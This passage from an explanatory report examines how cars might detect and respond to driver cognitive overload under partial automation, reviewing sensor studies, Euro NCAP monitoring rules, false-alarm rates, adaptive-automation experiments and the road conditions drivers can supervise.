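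Azimi and colleagues offer two explanations. Waiting for something to go wrong may itself be demanding, and the memory task may have given participants something definite to concentrate on. Or participants may have neglected the memory task and watched the road. Another possibility is that participants rated the whole episode, including the takeover, which felt easy after a memory test. The first explanation would matter most for Level 2, because it would mean that a driver who is only watching is not a low-load baseline.

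The skin-conductance result is weaker than it looks, because the number of responses fell but the number per minute did not change significantly. If the recordings with a side task were shorter, they would contain fewer responses even with no difference in arousal.

Heart-rate variability did not differ significantly between the tasks overall. But its average was close to 200 milliseconds, several times the usual value for a resting adult, so the wristband probably missed or misplaced some heartbeats. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that load has no effect on the heart.

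The researchers also shone near-infrared light through participants' foreheads to measure oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain, which usually rises with mental effort. It was lower in some of the side-task conditions. Azimi and colleagues suggest in one part of the paper that driving and the side task were competing for the brain's limited capacity, and in another that watching without a side task was the more demanding condition. A low reading could therefore mean too much demand or less demand than before, and a car would have to decide which within seconds.

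The type of hazard affected the takeovers much more than load did. Without a side task, participants needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and less than nine to get past the crashed car. Neither side task changed these times significantly, so even a perfect measure of side-task load would have predicted little about how long the manoeuvres took. That might not hold at Level 2, where the driver first has to notice the hazard.

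A detector can also appear to recognise poor vigilance when it has detected distraction instead. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026), drivers in a simulator took part in a virtual meeting before having to take control. The most useful physiological predictor of their vigilance was how much they looked at the meeting. A camera could measure that in a real car, but the measurement would not help detect a Level 2 driver who was missing hazards without a meeting to look at.

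### Estimating load without body sensors

A car could watch what the driver does and occasionally ask how they feel, instead of measuring the body. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, August 2026) presents such a method, which estimates a driver's trust in the automation, perceived risk and workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Many estimation methods produce a best guess and a probability distribution around it. This one keeps a set of all the values that are still possible. Each second, a model of the individual driver predicts how the set will move, for example towards higher workload when the car enters roadworks:

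next state = A × current state + B × task complexity + C + error

The numbers A, B and C differ between drivers. The method assumes only that the error stays within certain limits, so the set of possible values grows a little with each prediction. The software then removes values that don't fit what the driver does. For example, if this driver normally uses the automation only when trust is above 0.65 and risk is below 0.3, and is using it now, the software removes many combinations of low trust and high risk. When the driver reports their state, it also removes values too far from the report. If no values remain, the model was wrong, and the software refits it.

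The researchers tested the method with 20 people in a simulator with Level 3 automation, on a route with roadworks. Participants could switch the automation on and off whenever they wanted, and reported their trust, workload and perceived risk when the car stopped at junctions. The researchers analysed data from 15 of them. They excluded two who crashed and three who did not switch the automation on or off during the part of the drive used to fit the model, because those drives contained no switches to fit it to.

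For 11 people, the estimated set was compatible with at least 75% of their later reports. A high score means little if the set is large, because a large set is compatible with almost anything. For one person with a perfect score, the set covered on average 38% of all possible values. For another, it covered only 0.4%, which is much more impressive. Several scores were exactly 75%, which suggests that the researchers had only a few reports to check for each person.

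These scores don't measure how well the method detects high workload. For each person, the software kept only the states that helped to predict whether they used the automation. Jeevanandam and Jain describe two participants' results in detail, and for both the software kept only trust and risk, so those participants' scores don't involve workload.

The method predicted use of the automation moderately well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.74 when predicting 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 at 60 seconds, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for a conventional method. This advantage may not be reliable, because the study had few participants and they differed widely.

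The method would also be hard to use in partial automation on a motorway, because there are no red lights at which to ask questions. An attentive driver might leave the automation on for an hour, which would give the software very little behaviour to learn from.

### Drivers the model has not seen

Testing a classifier on people whose recordings helped to train it can greatly overstate its accuracy. If one participant has a naturally fast heartbeat and did mostly difficult tasks, the software may learn to recognise that person instead of high load, and will still score well on more recordings of the same person. A stricter test trains the classifier on all drivers but one and then tests it on the driver left out, just as a new car would have to assess a buyer whose data was not used in training.

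None of the studies above reports such a test for overload. Scanlon's and Azimi's teams compared conditions but did not build a classifier. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a separate model to each person and tested it later in the same drive. This shows whether a model still works a little later for the person it was fitted to, but not whether it would work for a new driver, or for the same driver on another day, such as after a bad night's sleep.

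Research on driver workload at Level 2 is especially scarce. Jeevanandam and Jain list ten earlier methods of estimating people's mental states while they work with automation. Four cover workload, and only one of those, published by Wortelen and colleagues in 2019, involves partially automated driving. It estimates workload from the driving scene and the driver's actions.

A carmaker could gradually fit a model to each driver over many trips. But the carmaker would need to know when the driver had been overloaded on those trips, and a driver's failure to notice a hazard usually leaves no evidence unless there is a crash or near miss.

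### What cars on sale measure

Production systems mostly estimate where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are closed, which is simpler than detecting overload. A camera, usually infrared so that it works at night, follows the driver's head, eyes and eyelids, and software makes the estimates from the images.

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars in the EU have needed a distraction warning. According to a UK government memorandum, it responds when the driver looks for too long at an area where they might be using a distracting object, such as a handheld phone. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h and above, and six seconds at lower speeds. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. The six-second limit applies from 20 km/h, and the look must be continuous to trigger the warning, according to *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*,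 a guide from Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring technology.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds, so even a distracted driver may get the warning late. An overloaded driver who keeps looking at the road will not get one. If high load makes drivers stare straight ahead, an overloaded driver may appear more attentive than one who checks the mirrors.

Other countries may adopt the same approach, because in March 2026 WP.29 adopted a proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new type-approval regulation* (2026) describes the regulation as covering prolonged distraction of the driver's "visual focus".

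Euro NCAP asks for more than the law does. Its July 2026 protocol awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring:

| State | What the system should detect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting three to four seconds | 5 |
| Short distractions | Looks away that add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone | 5 |
| Drowsiness | A risky level of sleepiness | 2 |
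| Other impairment | Effects of alcohol or drugs, for example | 2 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for one to two seconds | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for three seconds or more | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for at least six seconds | 2 |

Under the protocol, cars earn no points for detecting overload or cognitive distraction, where the driver's eyes are on the road but their mind is elsewhere. The protocol accepts other methods of detecting short distractions, but it still defines those distractions by where the driver looks.

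Euro NCAP divides driver states into those a driver can reverse immediately, such as looking at a phone, and those that require time away from driving to recover. If resource theory is right, overload belongs in the second group, since a driver who has run short of attention can't recover just by looking back at the road. But the tests for that group cover sleep, impairment and unresponsiveness.

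The protocol also shows how much work is needed to turn a laboratory result into a usable product. To earn points, a camera system has to work for people aged 16 to 80, with any skin colour, by day and by night, and when the driver wears a face mask. An overload detector would have to work under all the same conditions, and also in hot weather and for drivers who take heart medication. The participants in Scanlon's and Azimi's studies were about 27 years old on average, and technicians fitted their sensors.

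According to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers also evaluate each car on the road and may withhold or withdraw points for a feature that drivers would find seriously unacceptable. An overload detector would probably struggle to meet this standard, because even a fairly accurate one could annoy drivers with warnings that are mostly false alarms.

### Why most alerts could be false

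Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is overloaded during 5% of minutes, and that the car judges every minute whether the driver is overloaded. It detects 85% of the overloaded minutes and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. No study has shown that a car can be this accurate with new drivers.

An hour then contains three overloaded minutes and 57 others. On average, the car gives 2.55 correct alerts (85% of 3) and 5.7 false ones (10% of 57). Only about 31% of its alerts are right, and the driver gets nearly six false alerts an hour. In general:

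share of alerts that are right = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the share of minutes with overload, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how common overload is:

| Minutes with overload | Correct alerts an hour | False alerts an hour | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 5.9 | 8% |
| 5% | 2.6 | 5.7 | 31% |
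| 30% | 15.3 | 4.2 | 78% |

If drivers are overloaded in 5% of minutes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4.5% for half of the alerts to be correct, and to about 0.5% for nine in ten to be correct. Drivers who get mostly false alerts will probably start to ignore the correct ones too.

The car could respond only after detecting overload in three successive minutes. If its errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 10% in a single minute to 0.1% over three, and the car would still catch about 61% of overloaded periods that lasted exactly three minutes. But the errors would often have a lasting cause, such as a hot cabin that makes the driver sweat throughout the trip, so waiting would remove far fewer false alarms than this. At 110 km/h, the car would also travel 5.5 kilometres before it responded.

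It might be better to use the detector only where overload is likely, such as in fog or heavy merging traffic. When overload is common, nearly four in five alerts are correct, as the last row of the table shows. But the alerts would then depend as much on information about the road as on measurements of the driver.

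## What the car should do when it detects overload

A car that reliably detected overload would also need a useful way to respond. If the driver is driving by hand, automation can take over some of the work. A driver supervising automation has to watch both the road and the system. More automation would not remove that work, and handing back the controls would add steering and braking to it. Slowing down, delaying messages or arranging a stop looks more promising, but the most relevant driving experiments tested distracted drivers, so their results may not apply to overloaded ones.

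### Adaptive automation and its triggers

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton cited Scerbo's chapter "Adaptive Automation". An adaptive system can change what it does by itself, whereas in an adaptable system the person makes the change (Johnson, 2025). Cruise control is adaptable because the driver switches it on. A car that slowed down because its driver seemed overloaded would be adaptive.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues list four kinds of trigger in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, and designers can combine them. An event trigger responds to the situation, so a car might lighten the driver's load whenever it enters roadworks. This is simple, but the car responds the same way whether the driver is fresh or exhausted. A performance trigger responds to what the driver does, such as braking late. But drivers supervising the automation do very little that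 a car could assess, and according to *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*, a drop in performance becomes measurable only once the person is already impaired.

A model-based trigger relies on a prediction, for example that 40 minutes of fog is too much for most drivers. A physiological trigger uses signals such as heart rate or brain activity. A car could record these continuously, even while the driver's hands are still, but it is often unclear what they mean.

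These triggers don't determine how the car should respond. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify triggers separately from the ways a system can change its behaviour. The car could respond to the same heart-rate reading by slowing down, making the cabin quieter or handing control back to the driver.

### A task controlled by brain activity

Researchers built working adaptive systems of this kind in the 1990s. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) used an operator's EEG to switch a task between automatic and manual control. They compared several formulas for how engaged the operator was, and this one worked best:

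engagement index = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

A higher index is meant to show greater alertness. The researchers judged each formula by whether the system was stable when it counteracted changes in engagement (negative feedback) and unstable when it amplified them (positive feedback). Passing this test shows that the index responds to the task, but not that a high value means overload.

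Mikulka, Scerbo and Freeman (2002), in *Effects of a Biocybernetic System on Vigilance Performance*, applied the approach to vigilance. A report from the same laboratory, Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, describes such a loop in detail. It ran as follows under negative feedback:

1. Four electrodes, two at the front of the head and two at the back, recorded EEG while the participant watched pairs of vertical lines flash on a screen and looked for pairs that were slightly longer.
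2. Software calculated the engagement index over the last 20 seconds and updated it every two seconds.
3. The software compared the index with the participant's own baseline from a practice session.
4. If the index was more than 0.4 standard deviations below the baseline, the lines flashed 60 times a minute. If it was more than 0.4 above, they flashed six times a minute. In between, they flashed 20 times a minute.
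5. The new rate could then change the participant's alertness, and with it the next reading.

Seventy people in seven groups did the task for 40 minutes. Participants under negative feedback detected a larger share of the targets in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Detection fell below 50% under positive feedback, where the loop sped up the task for people who were already highly engaged.

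Each participant whose EEG controlled the pace had a partner who saw the same sequence of fast and slow periods but whose own EEG had no effect on it. By the end, the partners of the negative-feedback group did about as well as the group itself. Freeman concluded that the changes in pace, rather than the feedback, might be responsible for the good performance, and wanted further experiments to check this. If so, changing the pace on a preset schedule might work as well as adjusting it by EEG.

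Later results were mixed. In a master's thesis from the same university, *Psychophysiological Measures and Performance Effects in an Adaptive Sustained Attention Task*, Hadley (2001) found that accuracy declined less in people whose own EEG controlled the pace. In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004) varied how many distracting items surrounded a green letter K. Only the positive-feedback group got worse over the 40 minutes, even though their partners saw the same displays. It therefore seems harmful for load to rise and fall at the wrong moments for a particular person. The study is weaker evidence that well-timed changes help, because the partners of the negative-feedback group did not get worse either.

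Bailey and colleagues tested 40 students on simulated flight tasks, using EEG to switch one task between manual and automatic control. Students whose own EEG controlled the switching did not perform significantly better than partners who got the same switches, but those prone to complacency did have a better grasp of the situation. Earlier studies that Bailey and colleagues cite found better manual tracking with such a system, so the approach can help with some tasks.

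The loop would be hard to copy in a car. Freeman's software could change how often the lines appeared, but a car can't reduce the traffic around it. The loop also gave people more to do when their engagement fell, which would suit a bored driver but not one whose attention was running out.

### Why more automation may not help

When someone driving by hand is struggling with heavy rain, a confusing junction and constant navigation instructions, automated steering could relieve them of one task. With partial automation on, however, the car is already steering and controlling its speed. Adding automatic lane changes would give the driver another function to supervise, and they would still have to watch everything else.

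Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, argues that automation should help remote operators of ground vehicles only if it relieves the mental resource under strain. An operator with too much to watch may benefit more from a sound that signals a target than from help with steering. By this reasoning, a supervising driver needs help with looking and judging, which Level 2 systems leave to the driver.

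Reducing the automation has the opposite problem, because suddenly handing back control would require an overloaded driver to steer and work the pedals while still looking for hazards. Yet many cars respond to inattention by reducing the automation. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) examined seven manufacturers' Level 2 systems from about 2017. Six of them could change or withdraw the automation when the driver seemed inattentive. Tesla's began with a message and a flashing border, added beeps, and withdrew automated steering about 30 seconds after the first warning.

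Handing control back may be reasonable for a driver who has stopped supervising, since doing so improved monitoring in Parasuraman's flight simulations, but it makes much less sense for a driver who is already supervising as hard as they can.

### Taking the wheel from a distracted driver, or giving it back

*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared the two directions in a simple desktop driving simulator. Thirty-one people drove for almost six minutes in each of three conditions, on a road with no other traffic. The speed stayed at 70 km/h, so they only had to steer. Six times in each drive, they heard a beep and had to look away to change a CD in a player beside them.

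In the manual condition, participants always steered. In the backup condition, participants steered, but the automation took over once they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In the forced-manual condition, the automation steered, but it switched off once participants had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and they had to steer. In both automated conditions, participants had to look back at the screen for about 4.5 seconds in total before control switched back.

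| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Participants who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced-manual condition had the best average lane-keeping because the automation steered perfectly for 76% of the drive. But at its worst, lane-keeping was far poorer than with the backup. A typical participant's car was at some point more than half outside the five-metre-wide lane. The simulator exaggerated this slightly, because the steering wheel could be off-centre when control returned, making the car jerk to one side.

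This experiment tested visual distraction, but the overloaded driver in the fog is already looking at the road and might steer better after the car returns control than somebody holding a CD. The experiment is still fairly good evidence against responding to busy drivers by giving them more work. The backup also worked partly because it never made a mistake and so needed no supervision, which isn't true of a Level 2 system.

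Warning drivers before handing back control also helps. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied a more highly automated simulated car that handed back control either at fixed intervals or when drivers had looked away for too long. Drivers steered more steadily after the fixed-interval hand-backs, which they could predict. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the gaze-triggered hand-backs came when drivers were least ready, but a hand-back triggered by overload would also come at a bad moment. The study looked at drivers who were disengaged from driving and did not test overload from supervising the automation.

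### Other ways to reduce the load

A car has several responses available besides changing who steers:

| Response | How it could help | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | More time to judge each hazard | Room to slow without surprising traffic behind | More vehicles overtake |
| Widen the gap | More time to react, and a better view ahead | Space in the lane | Other drivers cut in |
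| Simplify displays | Less to read | Control over the car's screens | Could hide something useful |
| Hold back messages | Fewer interruptions | A reliable way to rank urgency | An important message may come late |
| Point out a hazard | Less searching | Detection of that hazard | Can't show what the sensors miss |
| Offer a planned stop | A real rest once parked | A safe place to stop nearby | The driver must cope until then, and may refuse |
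| Take full responsibility | No supervising for a time | Automation that is safe without supervision | May be unavailable in difficult conditions |

Slowing down comes closest to what Freeman's loop did, because the driver meets stationary hazards less often. In Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's 2019 experiment, halving the speed from 60 to 30 mph would have reduced the number of parked cars passed from 30 a minute to 15, the rate at which participants missed fewer hazards. Halving the speed on a motorway would be dangerous, and slowing from 110 to 90 km/h would reduce the rate of stationary hazards by only 18%. At 90 km/h, the driver would have about 6 seconds instead of 4.9 before reaching a broken-down van that became visible at 150 metres.

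The extra second could matter a great deal, and the driver gets it without doing anything. But vehicles still travelling at the car's earlier speed would overtake it, and each one might cut in. Slowing down is therefore probably more useful in fog, where most traffic should be slowing anyway, than in the middle lane on a clear day.

Widening the gap to the vehicle ahead has a similar trade-off. Increasing it from two seconds to three gives the driver one more second to react if a lorry ahead brakes, and lets them see more of the road beyond the lorry, but in dense traffic another vehicle will soon fill the space.

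Simplifying displays and holding back messages carry less risk. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005) at Honeywell tested an adaptive system intended for soldiers, who could be overwhelmed by too many messages. It measured the soldier's mental state directly and in real time, and significantly improved the combined performance of person and machine. A similar system might help a driver whose car keeps showing messages, but it would help less if the load came from fog and merging lorries, since silencing the navigation would remove only a small part of that load.

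Highlighting hazards helps the driver search for them, but the driver is supervising largely to find what the software has missed. If the car highlighted five vehicles and missed a broken-down van, the driver might pay even less attention to the van. The software could also flag objects it detected with low confidence, which would catch more of the dangerous ones but cause more false alarms.

The driver would get real rest only if the car stopped or took full responsibility for driving. To take responsibility, it would have to work as a Level 3 system for that stretch and give the driver enough warning before they had to supervise again. But such a system is most likely to be outside its design domain in fog and at roadworks, so this help may be unavailable when the driver most needs it.

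Some designers may prefer to avoid the driver's supervising role altogether. Cabrall and colleagues' 2019 survey lists this as one of six ways to deal with the problem, but fewer than about 5% of the influential studies they reviewed recommended it. About half recommended reducing the role objectively, such as by using the automation for less time or in fewer situations.

### Responding to both the driver and the road

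In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a backup should respond only to the driver's eyes or also to the road. Looking away for three seconds is less dangerous on an empty straight road than just before a bend.

The experiment assigned 91 students to seven groups. Two groups supervised a Level 2 system, one drove with no automation, and four drove with a backup that could steer and gradually slow the car. In two of the backup groups, the system took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. In the other two, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Everyone did a visual memory task on a laptop throughout the drive, which lasted less than three minutes. A fallen tree appeared after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the supervised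 automation would drive into both.

The supervising participants were distracted for 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those with a backup. According to steering and braking records, the supervising participants did not respond to 16 of the 52 obstacles they met. The experimenter, who watched the backup groups, judged that they had not tried to avoid three of 102. This difference is large, although the researchers measured the two results in different ways.

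Taking the road into account made the backup much less intrusive. It was also less annoying, at least in the versions that told participants when it was active: satisfaction averaged 6.3 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the version that responded to the eyes alone. The collisions are less reassuring:

| How participants drove | Time distracted | Time under automated control | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
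| No automation | 53% | none | 0 of 24 |
| Backup, eyes only | 52% | 56% | 12 of 52 |
| Backup, eyes and road | 56% | 17% | 33 of 50 |

Cabrall and colleagues concluded that taking the road into account did not make the backup less safe, because participants spent similar amounts of time off the road and rated their safety similarly in both versions. But participants hit the obstacles almost three times as often in the version that took the road into account. The researchers attributed 18 of the 45 collisions to simulator malfunctions. In another 19, the participant tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation.

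Those problems may be fixable, so the collisions don't rule out the general idea. The eyes-only version also slowed people down more, to an average of about 47 km/h instead of 60, which may have given them more time. But drivers with the same distracting task and no automation hit nothing, so it is too early to call either backup safer than ordinary driving. Even the reported reduction in time off the road, from 7% to 4%, was not quite statistically significant.

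The experiment again tested distraction, so neither version would have responded to an overloaded driver who kept looking at the road. Overload detection could still combine two kinds of evidence. For example, the car might slow down only when the driver showed physiological signs of strain and the stretch of road was difficult.

Jeevanandam and Jain's 2026 method also combines the two, since it predicts the driver's state partly from the complexity of the road. A car might use this prediction to start slowing before the roadworks instead of waiting for the driver to struggle. But they tested how well the software could track a driver's state, not how a car should respond to it.

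### Oscillation

An effective response will tend to remove the signal that triggered it. For example, the driver's heart rate may return to normal after the car slows down. If the car then speeds up, the load returns and the cycle starts again.

This could easily happen with Freeman's settings. If the engagement index were normally distributed around its baseline, it would be more than 0.4 standard deviations away about 69% of the time, even with no lasting change in the person. The switching may also affect the measurement. People who saw 60 flashes a minute throughout had an index of 5.7 to 5.9, but when the rate kept changing, the index at 60 flashes a minute was between 7 and 9. Freeman took this as a sign that the switching itself made people more aroused.

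*Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* acknowledges that the same index has proved unstable in adaptive computer games. In the system it describes, thresholds were set for each person during calibration, and a colour on the screen changed gradually. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, treats stabilisation as a separate design question and compares transferring all of a function with transferring part of it.

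Another solution is to make a response harder to end than to start. In Cabrall and colleagues' 2018 experiment, 1.5 seconds of looking away started the backup, and 4.5 seconds of looking back ended it. For overload, a car might wait for several calm minutes before returning to its earlier speed. This would prevent constant speed changes, but it would also prolong the response to every false alarm.

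### False triggers

How much evidence a car needs before it responds should depend on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that a detection is correct, B the benefit of responding to a driver who really is overloaded, and C the cost of responding to one who isn't. Responding is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier example of a fairly accurate detector, only 31% of detections were correct when drivers were overloaded 5% of the time. For the car's response to do more good than harm overall, the benefit of responding to a correct detection would then have to be more than 2.2 times the harm of responding to a false one. If drivers were overloaded only 1% of the time, the benefit would have to be more than 11 times the harm.

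Delaying a reminder about the next service does almost no harm, so a car could do it on weak evidence of overload. Slowing down needs better evidence. Handing control back to the driver without warning could cause a crash, and it is hard to imagine a detector accurate enough to justify it. A sensible system might start with the low-risk responses and offer a stop only if the signs of overload continued.

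Designers could also avoid some false triggers by letting drivers ask for help. In a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, participants could press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. These participants reported higher workload than partners who got the same help without asking, and did worse at another task. Deciding when to ask seems to have added to their workload. A button that slowed the car for the next ten minutes would require far fewer decisions, but it wouldn't help drivers who don't notice their performance getting worse.

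### Confusion about who is driving

A driver needs to know what the car is doing and what they still have to do themselves. When a car slows in heavy traffic, the driver may wrongly assume that the software has detected a hazard and is responding to it. The 19 collisions in which participants in Cabrall and colleagues' study could not regain control show a different kind of confusion, in which the driver and the automation act against each other.

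In the 2018 experiment, the designers used a status bar that was green when the automation was on, yellow when control was about to return to the driver and red when it was off. Three participants complained about it. In the 2020 experiment, they hid the backup's status from some participants and found no significant disadvantage. That might be acceptable for a backup that acts briefly while someone believes they are driving. Hiding who is steering would be a bad idea in a Level 2 car, because the driver has to know whether to steer. Whatever the display shows, the driver's steering or braking should override the automation immediately.

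### Relying on the safeguard

Drivers may take more risks once they know the car will help them. In Cabrall and colleagues' 2018 experiment, participants looked away from the road more with the backup than when driving manually, and scored slightly higher on the CD task. They also seemed to look away slightly more under the forced-manual arrangement than in fully manual driving, even though looking away made them lose the automation.

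Hiding the backup was partly meant to keep drivers from relying on it. But participants who could see its status were no more distracted than those who couldn't (53% of the time, compared with 55%). The drives may have been too short for anyone to learn to rely on it. Owners would also eventually discover a hidden backup or read about it in the manual.

If the car responds to overload by slowing down and leaving a wider gap, drivers can't easily use that help to read text messages. But they might set off in thick fog, or skip a stop when tired, because they expect the car to notice if driving becomes too much for them. A slightly inconvenient response, such as slowing down, may discourage this, but it may also lead drivers to switch the system off.

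## Which driving conditions can a person supervise?

If partial automation were available only where a person can supervise it, the car would not have to measure its driver's state, but someone would have to decide beforehand which roads and conditions qualify. On real roads, supervising seems to take more attention in busy traffic than in light traffic. But drivers' attention may drift most on the quietest roads, so limiting automation to those roads isn't necessarily safest. The best on-road studies compare too few conditions to identify a good middle range of workload.

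### What the car can handle and what a person can catch

A road is suitable for partial automation only if the automation can drive it and the driver can notice and respond in time when the automation fails. A road can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

A driver can't reliably catch the automation's failures in thick fog, even if the car follows the lane markings and the vehicle ahead correctly almost all the time. At 100 km/h with 50 metres of visibility, a stationary van comes into view 1.8 seconds before impact.

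The reverse could happen on a clear day on a straight, empty country road whose lane markings have worn away. The automated steering keeps switching off, but the driver can see for half a mile and easily corrects the car each time. A person can supervise the automation on this road, although it is of little use.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) mostly reflects the first condition. Better software would widen the domain but might make supervision harder. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) uses the term "irony of automation" for the fact that people find it harder to keep paying attention to a system as it becomes more reliable. If an update reduced failures from one an hour to one in 100 hours, drivers would probably become less likely to catch each remaining failure, so a limit based on what they could supervise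 before the update might be wrong.

### What makes up the monitoring load

To set a limit, a carmaker would need to break the monitoring load into parts it could measure or estimate:

| Part of the load | Possible measure | Easier to supervise | Harder to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to inspect | Junctions, crossings and road users a minute | Light motorway traffic | A shopping street |
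| Predictability | How many places a hazard could come from | Traffic all moving one way | Side roads and parked cars on both sides |
| Visibility | Distance at which the driver can see a stopped car | A straight road in daylight | Fog, a bend or low sun |
| Time to respond | Seconds left once a failure becomes apparent | A slow drift towards the lane edge | A missed pedestrian close ahead |
| Trip length | Minutes of supervising since the last rest | The first ten minutes | The second hour |

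Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's 2019 experiment varied the first two and found more misses when either became harder. It kept visibility and viewing time the same for everyone, so it can't show how much extra visibility would make up for a higher rate of events.

The time to respond can be surprisingly short on a slow street, because the driver may not know that the automation has failed until it doesn't brake. Suppose the car normally brakes for a pedestrian at a gentle 3 m/s², while an emergency stop reaches 8 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, gentle braking has to start v²/6 metres before the pedestrian and emergency braking v²/16 metres before. The driver's time to notice the missing braking and respond, in seconds, is therefore:

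time to respond = v/6 − v/16

This gives about 3.2 seconds at 110 km/h but only 0.9 seconds at 30 km/h. Mishler and Chen's participants took slightly over a second just to press a space bar. A driver on a city street who waits to see whether the car will brake may therefore be too late to stop. To be safe, they would have to brake before knowing whether the car would, which makes the automation much less useful. A collision at the lower speed would be less severe, however.

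Research on conditional automation (Level 3) offers no single figure for how much time drivers need to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of that research, reports that takeover times vary strongly with the driver and the situation, and that times on real roads can differ substantially from those in simulators. Level 3 drivers also get a request to take over, whereas a driver supervising partial automation may get no warning.

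### Counting junctions

A rough count of junctions and exits shows how much ordinary roads differ from the 2019 experiment. At 30 km/h, a car travels 500 metres a minute, so on a street with a junction every 100 metres, the driver has to check five junctions a minute, as well as any pedestrians. At 60 mph, a car travels a mile a minute, so on a motorway with an exit every two miles, it passes one every two minutes.

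Participants in the experiment inspected 15 or 30 cars a minute. A driver on the street passes only 5 junctions a minute, and a driver on the motorway passes one exit every two minutes. But if each 100-metre stretch of street also contained a crossing and a cyclist, the driver would have 15 things to check a minute. If each stretch contained five things besides the junction, the total would reach 30, which seems quite possible on a shopping street.

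The comparison is rough because some of these events demand more attention than others. A driver may need only one glance at an empty junction but several at one with a traffic light, a turning lorry and people waiting to cross. The motorway count also excludes vehicles that overtake or change lane.

Failures are also much rarer on the road than in the experiment, because a usable automated system has to handle nearly every junction correctly. A driver on a street could therefore have to look as much as in the experiment but encounter far fewer failures.

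### Busy and quiet motorways

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) compared supervision on two Dutch motorways. All 16 participants drove a Tesla Model S on both roads, by hand and with Autopilot. Eight were experienced Autopilot users, and the other eight had never used driving automation.

The busy road was the eastern side of Amsterdam's ring, which had 10 to 13 slip roads, depending on the direction. The quiet one was a straight motorway with two lanes in each direction and no slip roads between the two towns it connected. Each condition lasted about ten minutes. For half of that time, participants did a detection response task, pressing a button whenever they heard a tone. They also rated their workload on a version of the NASA-TLX:

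| Drivers and road | Felt workload, manual | Felt workload, automated | Response time, manual | Response time, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, quiet | 32% | 10% | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Experienced, busy | 48% | 24% | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Inexperienced, quiet | 30% | 25% | 420 ms | 451 ms |
| Inexperienced, busy | 43% | 43% | 460 ms | 532 ms |

On the busy road, the experienced drivers felt half as much workload with Autopilot on, but responded 57 ms more slowly. Across both groups, automation slowed responses by an average of 38 ms, with a slowdown of 64 ms on the busy road and 13 ms on the quiet one. The difference between these two slowdowns narrowly missed statistical significance. Traffic had a larger effect than automation, with responses 99 ms slower on the busy road than on the quiet one.

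Underload can also slow responses, but Stapel and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that explanation here: participants did not feel sleepier with the automation on, their responses did not slow over time, and the effect seemed larger in busy traffic. They concluded that attentive supervision produces a healthy workload, slightly higher than in manual driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* also reports higher measured workload with Level 2 automation than without it.

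However, an instructor sat beside Stapel's participants, and the researchers repeatedly told them to stay attentive. The results therefore show how demanding supervision is for people who do it properly. An owner alone in the car may find the task easy and put less effort into it.

Drivers' own sense of their workload is therefore a poor basis for a limit. Experienced owners would probably say that automation helps most in busy traffic, where their measured load rose most. Traffic density is not clearly a better basis. Among participants on the same road, those in denser traffic did not respond more slowly, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

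Averages can also hide brief peaks in load. The main comparison excluded lane changes, during which participants responded about a quarter of a second more slowly. A limit based on average traffic could therefore allow automation on a road with moments of very high demand.

### An hour behind another car

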